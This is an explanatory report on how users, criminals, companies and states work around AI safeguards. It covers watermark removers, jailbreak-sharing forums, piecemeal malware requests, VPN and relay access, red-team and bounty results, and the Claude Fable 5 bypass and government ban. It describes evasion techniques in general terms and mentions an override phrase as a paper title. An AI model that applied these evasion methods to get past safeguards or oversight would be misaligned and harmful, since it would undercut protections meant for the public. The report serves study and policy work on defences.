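# How people, companies and states work around AI safeguards

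## Safeguards and the ways people respond to them

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that text from its Claude models would carry a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that a detector can find. Within days Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, released a free tool meant to remove it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*, the first version took Meyer about five hours to build, and by August 19 the tool had more than 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

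The watermark is a safeguard, which is a technical, commercial or legal measure meant to limit harmful use of AI. Meyer intended the tool as a countermove, which is an adaptation that someone makes because a safeguard exists and that weakens its effect. It can be hard to establish either that the safeguard prompted the adaptation or that the adaptation weakened the safeguard.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines safeguards more narrowly, as technical measures that developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. This definition excludes bans on selling chips to particular countries and laws that require labels. The wider definition works better for studying countermoves, because people's responses to a restriction are not limited to the same category. Someone blocked by a technical filter may respond commercially,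 by switching to another company.

### Where protection can sit

Developers can add the earliest safeguards during training, by removing dangerous material from the training data and then training the model to decline harmful requests. For the second step, they usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Developers also collect prompts that have fooled the model and train it to refuse them, a practice called adversarial training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 contributing experts, explains that this practice lags behind attacks because a developer needs specific examples of a failure before it can train against them. Attackers therefore look for new prompts while developers patch the old ones. An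 update to the previous edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time against models from 2025 and earlier when they had ten attempts.

A trained refusal is only a tendency, and a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) can overcome it. Many providers therefore add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier, which Anthropic added to its Fable 5 model in the summer of 2026, stopped one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Classifiers require extra computation, and they sometimes miss harmful content or block harmless requests, an error called a false positive.

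Providers can also apply safeguards to customers instead of requests. They watch accounts for signs of misuse, ban some, ask others for proof of identity, and refuse service to whole countries. The reach of these measures depends on who deals with the end user. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that providers apply while a model is running, notes that OpenAI recommends identity checks to businesses that build on its models but does not enforce this advice.

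Marks on output work after the text or picture exists. They include watermarks and provenance metadata, which is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. Neither prevents anything, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says they make a model's output less anonymous by connecting it to its source.

A developer first decides whether to release a model, to whom, and in what form. Governments can overrule that decision. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, apparently because officials had learned of a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. Most AI law is milder. California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety plans and incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European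 Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content, which is why Claude's text has a watermark.

Finally, states can apply safeguards to hardware by restricting who buys the chips that advanced models need. Engineers are also developing mechanisms to verify what computations a chip is running, though Bengio and colleagues caution that some of these need specialised equipment and that they cannot monitor for every kind of threat.

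### Closed and open-weight models

How much of this protection a user can remove depends mostly on where the model runs. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. A closed model's weights stay on computers that the developer or its partners control, and users send requests to those computers. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and change its weights. Other arrangements fall in between. For example, some developers keep the weights but let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples.

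| Protection | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Users look for prompts that get past them | Users can retrain the model until it stops refusing |
| Classifier | Runs on the provider's computers | Runs only if the user chooses to install it |
| Account checks and bans | The provider can enforce them | A downloaded copy needs no account |
| Text watermark added during writing | The provider controls the step that adds it | The user controls that step |
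| Withdrawal of the model | The provider can switch it off | Existing copies keep working |

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for measuring what open-weight models can do once their safeguards are removed, concludes that there are few ways to defend such models and many to compromise them. Hosting sites can delete a harmful version, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters casual users. Deletion does little against someone who has already saved a copy.

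Once users can download a model, filtering harmful material out of its training data holds up better than other safeguards. Users can undo a trained refusal because the knowledge behind it is still in the weights, whereas a model never learns the material that its developer filtered out. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which such filtering resisted harmful retraining ten times as effectively as defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

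Open-weight models are capable enough for this to matter. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead, so someone who switches to an open-weight model to avoid safeguards gives up only months of progress. People disagree about what follows from this. Open weights let poorer institutions study and adapt models they could not afford to train, and let people keep sensitive data on their own machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect, though it grants that fine-tuning removes a model's guardrails with minimal computing resources.

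### Six responses

People who meet a safeguard and do not simply accept it have roughly six courses open to them.

- They can get past it, by rewording a request, disguising it or splitting it into parts that look harmless one at a time.
- They can remove it. This is mainly a matter of open-weight models, and it has produced a supply of refusal-stripped models, altered so that they rarely refuse anything.
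- They can enter under another identity: a disguised location, someone else's account, or a relay service, meaning an intermediary that resells access to a model, often to people its developer excludes.
- They can erase the mark, whether that is a watermark, a visible logo or the metadata in a file.
- They can change provider. When harmful activity moves elsewhere because a safeguard has closed one route, the result is displacement, and how much of the harm moves is a question for measurement.
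- They can avoid the rule. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how one operates so that a stricter rule does not apply.

Not everyone has the same options. A European who dislikes Claude's watermark cannot avoid it by pretending to be in another country, because Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that the company applies the mark worldwide, having found no durable way to limit it by region. That person can still remove the mark or change provider, and some subscribers did cancel. Changing provider will help less as the other large developers that signed the same EU code of practice add their own marks.

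People also combine these responses. A group that a provider has banned may return through a relay service and then reword its requests so that the new account lasts longer.

### Who does it, and why

Many people who work around safeguards mean no harm. Meyer told reporters that watermarking was "the wrong answer to a real problem", because it marks a text whether Claude wrote all of it or only helped edit it. CREATe, a university centre for copyright research, noted that the maker of a tool for getting around watermarking claimed to be motivated only by a dislike of the method, with no interest in fraud or in hiding copyright infringement.

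False positives give people another harmless motive for working around safeguards. In a June statement, Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad. *Beyond Training* found no documented appeals process for refusals by Anthropic's classifiers. A security engineer who is wrongly blocked and has nobody to appeal to can drop the task, reword the request or go elsewhere, two of which are on the list above. Such users also create demand for bypasses that people with worse purposes can then use.

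Hobbyists tend to treat a refusal as a puzzle. Some want a picture that the model will not draw. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in the autumn of 2025, users got around a block on a historical figure's name by describing the figure instead. About half a dozen websites also offered to remove the visible logo from any Sora video. 404 Media tested three of them for *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, and each removed the logo in seconds.

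Criminals will work around a model's refusals to get a working product. OpenAI described a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malicious software. The model refused direct requests, so the operator mostly asked for component pieces of code. OpenAI's wider threat report of October 2025 describes this as the general pattern. The models refused openly malicious requests, and OpenAI (2025) generally saw the people behind such requests ask for things that seemed innocuous.

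Companies' motive is usually money. A firm may want to avoid the cost of complying with a legal duty, or to train its own model on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation) whose developer will not sell to it.

States write rules, and people who work for them also try to get around the rules of others. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT refused to help a user with links to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister.

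### When a safeguard provokes the response

Not every bad use of AI is evidence that safeguards fail or backfire. A countermove counts as "provoked" only if it would not have happened without the safeguard.

Plain misuse does not count as a countermove, because it is not a response to a safeguard. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to scam operations in Poipet, Cambodia, which had used ChatGPT for romance fraud and fake investments (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*). The scammers wanted persuasive messages, which ChatGPT can write, and they would have done the same thing with less trouble if there had been no filters or bans. OpenAI also blocked new registrations. If the groups had then come back on borrowed accounts, only the return would have been a countermove.

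The Russian-speaking malware developer's case passes the test, at least for the method used. A developer would have little reason to request a program in disconnected pieces if one plain request would work, and OpenAI reports that the refusals came before the piecemeal requests.

A single operation often combines ordinary misuse with a countermove against safeguards. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian group behind a sham research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, which is ordinary misuse, and reached it through VPNs (services that disguise a user's location) because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI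 bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, describes another Russian cluster that had also used VPNs. This looks like a countermove, but covert operations have other reasons to hide their location, and some of these operators might well have used VPNs even without a regional block.

Changes of provider raise the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model, and says that such actors may use different models at different stages. This could be displacement, or the operator could have chosen one product for its better translation and another for its lower price, as any office might. Telling the two apart would require knowing what the operator did just before and after a refusal.

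Even the market for watermark removers can't be attributed entirely to Claude's watermark. New tools appeared within days of the watermark's announcement, and US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week, which is about as strong as evidence from timing gets. But SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) also counts existing services for evading AI detectors as part of this market. Claude's watermark did not create those services and at most gave them something new to advertise.

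In mid-August, nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the tools weakened the watermark, because the company had not released its detector. SC Media noted that many of the tools focused on deleting metadata or hidden characters. Anthropic says that a complete rewrite removes the watermark and that light editing probably does not. It also says that the watermark contains no hidden characters, so a tool that only deletes them has no effect on the watermark, even though it was made in response to it.

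## Sharing prompts that get past refusals

People usually get past a refusal by changing the prompt, and a prompt is easy to copy. One person may work for an evening to find a wording that works, and thousands of others can then paste it in seconds. The developer can also find the wording, either on the site where people posted it or in its own records. Once the developer has patched the model, someone alters the prompt until it works again and posts the new version. The most useful prompts to share are universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests, so people with different aims can use the same one.

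### The cycle in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded the first year of this exchange. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' labels. In some, users told the model to play a character. In others, they lied about the request or claimed special permission. Many prompts combined several approaches.

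Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days and produced nine prompts each on average. Shen and colleagues also report 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar prompts that an algorithm identified, not groups of people.

Shen and colleagues tested the prompts on six models, combining them with questions from 13 forbidden categories. The best five succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on November 6, 2023, and 71% of the prompts worked less than 10% of the time against it. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

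Small changes in wording made the safeguard much less effective. When the researchers changed 1% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 52%. It rose to 78% when they changed 5%, and to 86% when they changed 10%. A patch that fails after such small changes has probably learned to recognise particular texts. Rewording a known prompt takes much less effort than inventing one, so this kind of patch does little to hinder people who share prompts.

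These models are long out of date, and a later study casts doubt on whether the cycle makes attackers any cleverer. If each patch forced people to invent something harder, jailbreaks should have become more complex over time. To test this, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, scored about 104,000 chatbot conversations from a collection of 2.2 million on twelve measures, including length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was. Successful jailbreaks were slightly longer and more repetitive than ordinary conversations, but otherwise hardly different. In the one dataset with usable dates, the complexity of users' messages stayed roughly flat from April 2023 to May 2024. The models' answers became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attributed to model updates,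 and largely stayed that way. They conclude that the limits of human ingenuity hold attackers back while defences keep improving.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's side and the model's side as toxic, whatever the user intended. An abusive role play would count, while a polite request for help with a chemical weapon might well not. The data also predate the stronger classifiers of 2025 and the automated attacks of 2026. The study gives good reason to think that ordinary users were not becoming more sophisticated, but it provides much less evidence about the few who write the prompts that everyone else copies.

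### Where the groups went

People who share jailbreaks move between platforms even without being forced to. In Shen and colleagues' data, most jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord until August 2023. From September, more than three quarters came from prompt-sharing websites, a shift the researchers attribute to changing habits.

In late 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had grown from about 13,500 members in 2023 to more than 229,000. According to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, Reddit cited its Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site, and users complained that they got no warning. The ban pushed members to Discord servers, and some moved their prompts to decentralised platforms. The social network X changed its terms, effective January 15, 2026, to forbid jailbreaking and other prompts meant to override safety controls. Users who break this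 rule can lose their accounts.

It's unclear how many of the 229,000 followed the forum elsewhere. Most probably only read it, since in 2023 Shen and colleagues found only 183 accounts that had posted jailbreaks there. The ban removed a public page that casual readers could easily find. The people who wrote jailbreaks only needed another place to meet, and many already had one.

In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, which tracks threats across online platforms, says people discover techniques on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. He says they use X for promotion, though he calls this a subjective impression. If he is right, closing one site interrupts one part of the trade. Closing a public forum also makes it harder for AI developers to see new techniques, because they can read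 the forum freely but need an invitation to join a Discord server.

### What the people sharing want

In 2022 much of this was done for fun, for instance to get ChatGPT to tell a joke it was not supposed to tell. Researchers look for the same flaws to get them fixed. Other people have political aims, which vary widely. *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024), a report for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, describes jailbreaking by the far right. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) presents jailbreaking as a peaceful way for social media users to resist AI-driven bots in political arguments. These users override a safeguard that belongs to whoever runs the bot.

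Criminals sell jailbreaks alongside criminal chatbots. A *Flash Report* from ZeroFox, which sells threat intelligence, describes jailbreaks for several Claude models offered on Telegram in June 2026. ZeroFox calls the jailbreaks "alleged", and buyers have little protection against sellers whose jailbreaks don't work. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

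### How long it takes an expert

Developers have improved their defences a good deal since 2023, usually measured by how long a skilled tester needs to break them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works with developers to attack their models and find universal jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared the biological misuse safeguards of two models released six months apart. The earlier model's safeguards took 10 minutes to break, because a publicly known jailbreak still worked. The later model's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

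AISI nonetheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also found that more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness, and how much work a company had put into its defences mattered most.

A month later Anthropic reported a better result. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage defence for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first classifier, which takes little compute, reads signals from inside the model while it writes and passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that needs more. Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for breaking the defence. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts, and none found a universal jailbreak. The classifiers also rarely blocked harmless requests, flagging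 only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system.

The result depends on a strict definition of a universal jailbreak. Testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a universal jailbreak had to get the model to answer all eight with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. After 30 hours, one tester found an attack that got that much detail on more than five questions, which Anthropic counted as a "high-risk vulnerability". Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues describe a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on most questions in a domain, a definition this attack seems to meet.

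Participants in the bounty programme for an earlier version of the defence also found no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme then found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. The absence of a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme is therefore fairly weak evidence that a defence can resist the strongest attackers.

In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In April AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS thinks the technique began a period in which jailbreaks are easier to find.

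The tests differed too much for these figures to establish a trend, although side by side the figures seem to show defences improving 40-fold, then becoming almost unbreakable, then falling back to where they were in 2025.

Topic alone makes a large difference to how long a jailbreak takes. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, a 30-fold gap that is nearly as large as the improvement between the two models. A company that concentrates its defences on biology will do well in a biology test, but that result won't carry over to fraud or malware.

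How easily a model can be compromised also depends on the attacker's access. Davies reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Tests of closed models differ in what testers are given. Anthropic gave its later testers sample questions and grading rubrics, which made their work more efficient but which a real attacker would not have.

The figures also differ in the testers' skill and in what the hours count. AISI's seven hours is the time its experts needed to succeed, and it expects that a novice would need far longer. Anthropic's 1,736 hours is the total for everyone's attempts. A thousand people spending an hour each are not equivalent to one expert spending a thousand hours, particularly since the people who found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers took 27 hours on average.

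The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI removed some of these differences by testing four models under identical conditions and estimating what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published on July 29, 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. These results show a wide gap between companies and are better evidence for comparing them than any of the hour counts.

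Here, "held" means only that a model withstood the methods and spending used in this test. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive, so the claim did not come from a rival disputing the ranking.

The time it takes to break a model also doesn't measure how good the attacker's answers are. Some jailbreaks make answers less accurate, since a model that has to disguise its writing has less capacity left for the problem. On a set of difficult science questions, Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 got 74% right normally, but 49% under one type of attack and 32% under another. But AISI says its own universal jailbreaks give answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so a skilled enough attacker can avoid most of the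 loss in accuracy.

CNAS suggests that governments assess a jailbreak by four things: how many kinds of request it works for, whether it keeps working through long conversations and multi-step tasks, how dangerous the released material is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak is relevant mainly to the last of these, and only until someone publishes the prompt, after which anyone else can use it with almost no effort.

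### Bounties and reports

Someone who finds a jailbreak can post it, sell it, keep it or report it, and bounty programmes pay people to report it. In Anthropic's tests of four successive classifier systems, testers produced 21 attacks that the company rated high-risk, 13 of them against the oldest system. Some of the testers might not have looked for flaws without the money, but Anthropic learned of the flaws either way.

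Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such programmes reach too few people and cover too little. By their account, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For weapons-related findings, both require a researcher to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement has no time limit, and in Anthropic's case it covers flaws the company has already fixed. It may also prevent a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same flaw. The developer then grades the report against a rubric the researcher can't see. It has an incentive to give a low grade, because companies like to advertise how well their models withstand testing.

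Some people decline bounties that require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, one user of the forum Hacker News wrote that the subject was close to their interests but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask."

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both can be right, since blocking a class quickly is useful even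 if the underlying weakness remains, though the experience of 2023 suggests checking how much a prompt can be reworded before the block fails.

The critics have a stake in this, as FAR.AI tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper has submitted findings himself. They don't deny the need for secrecy. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, criminals can use it at once. But they want the secrecy to end once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, as it traditionally does in computer security. A coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports of security flaws to affected companies since 1988. In September 2025 AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre were already examining how far the computer security approach could apply to AI safeguards. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI,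 an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the Carnegie Mellon centre's existing process, though it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

After the US government's action over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a newer programme that meets much of the criticism. It takes reports of jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks from that model. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why this channel is open while the one for those weapons is closed, since the risks in biology are hardly smaller.

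Government pressure may also affect people who don't want to join a programme. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to be withholding a technique for fear that releasing it would lead to more bans on models. Outsiders can't check this while the technique stays private, and jailbreakers can benefit from a reputation for having unpublished methods. If the claim is true, the prospect of a ban kept the technique out of general circulation, but developers have had no chance to fix the flaw unless Pliny reported it privately.

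## Claude Fable 5: a bypass, a government ban and a stricter filter

Claude Fable 5 was the precedent for the bans that Pliny feared. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026 and withdrew it three days later to comply with a US government order. The model returned in July with one of its filters made stricter, and Anthropic loosened a different filter in August.

### A launch with a wide safety margin

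Anthropic released the model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 was open to anyone, but had classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

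Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets its own to also block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so the classifier misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable was much larger than at any earlier launch.

In a later post, Anthropic said its cybersecurity classifiers should always block requests for ransomware. They should also block exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw), because criminals and professional testers both do it and Anthropic can't yet reliably tell them apart. Anthropic counts finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk and debugging as benign. The margin covers much of the low-risk work and some of the benign work, so a programmer checking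 their own code could trigger a classifier.

A wide margin also limits what a jailbreak achieves. Many jailbreaks unblock one narrow behaviour, often one that Anthropic was blocking only as a precaution. But a wider margin gives testers more harmless behaviours to unblock, and each success can look like a serious failure to outsiders.

Anthropic expected complaints about the safeguards. The company's Dianne Na Penn said it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to divert fewer harmless requests over time (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Even the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

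### The safeguard users could not see

A bigger argument began within hours over a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its safety tests. The paragraph disclosed another safeguard, aimed at people who used Fable to develop rival frontier models. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage, which said the measures "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer these users, but less well. A longer excerpt in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists the possible methods: altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal state, or making small changes to its parameters. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

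There is a practical case for hiding a safeguard. Users who see a notice know that their wording failed, so a determined user can change it and try again until the notices stop. The automated technique that AISI published in February depends on such feedback. As CNAS explains, the technique needs no access to a model's internal parameters, because the attacker can learn enough from which attempts get through. Someone who receives a plausible but weakened answer gets no such feedback and may not realise there is anything to work around.

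Honest users get no notice either, so a researcher who received a poor answer from Fable could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened it on purpose. The researcher therefore had no reason to complain, rephrase the question or use another model. The safeguard would have affected very little traffic, but nobody working on AI could be sure that their own requests were unaffected.

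Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that such "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Goldman notes that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

Anthropic backed down and apologised within about a day, telling Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but made it visible, and flagged requests now went to Opus 4.8 like the others. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision on June 11.

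A company that tells users when it blocks a request needs another defence against people who probe its filter. Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It concedes that this policy has "real costs" in its dealings with customers.

### From a bypass to a ban

That same week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the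 leading AI companies' models.

The bypass set off the order, but it might not have been enough if officials had not already distrusted Anthropic. The government had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to an earlier Mythos model, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

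Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, and that the call included no details of the threat.

The order arrived shortly after 5 p.m. and barred foreign nationals from using either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never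 designed for publicly available AI systems.

### How serious the bypass was

Officials worried mainly about the model behind the filter. One told Axios that they did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the level set by Mythos. Fable is the same model with more safeguards, so a flaw in them might give an attacker some of Mythos's capabilities. At least five other companies had also called senior officials. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" for dismissing the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the flaw or paused access.

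Anthropic assessed the bypass by giving other models the same tasks Amazon had used it for. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to demonstrate how a flaw could be exploited. All eight models that Anthropic tested could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. On these results, the bypass had a capability gain close to zero, meaning it gave an attacker almost nothing beyond the tools already available.

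Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. The company asked Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who has advised the government, to review Amazon's report (Fortune, 2026). She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter urging the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

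Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in the report, but weaker evidence about whether someone could have extended the same technique to reach capabilities that only Mythos has. The officials' worry was plausible. CNAS notes that AISI, in its own testing, developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable within hours and adapted it to longer tasks within days.

Anthropic's account also shifted a little. On June 12 it described a demonstration that found "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On June 30 it also disclosed the exploit code, while still calling everything in the report routine defensive work. Exploit development is on Anthropic's own list of things Fable should block. That doesn't make the code dangerous, since weaker models could write it, but officials had some reason to see the report as more than a false alarm.

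### One filter tightened, another loosened

Anthropic considered the bypass minor but still trained the new classifier. Its success rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and success against a known attack may not carry over to a reworded one, as the 2023 patches to ChatGPT showed. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

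The government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day. The new classifier, added to fix the bypass, flagged more of programmers' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, even though the bypass had given attackers almost no help, according to Anthropic's own evidence.

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its filter. It had launched Fable with nearly all biology questions blocked, so a user who wanted help understanding a lab result got an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic thought Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it had no classifier precise enough to pick out the dangerous requests. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

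Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes the correction. Staff consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail. They then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In testing, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now mostly reach Fable, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model unless the user has specially vetted access.

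A reduction that large suggests that much of the original margin blocked requests of little use to an attacker. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research, but it did not say how many such requests now get through. That makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk.

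### A scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. After Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

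Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or attack tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

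The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, if a single output is dangerous enough by itself or if no fix will be available soon. If the capability gain is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0 without scoring the other axes.

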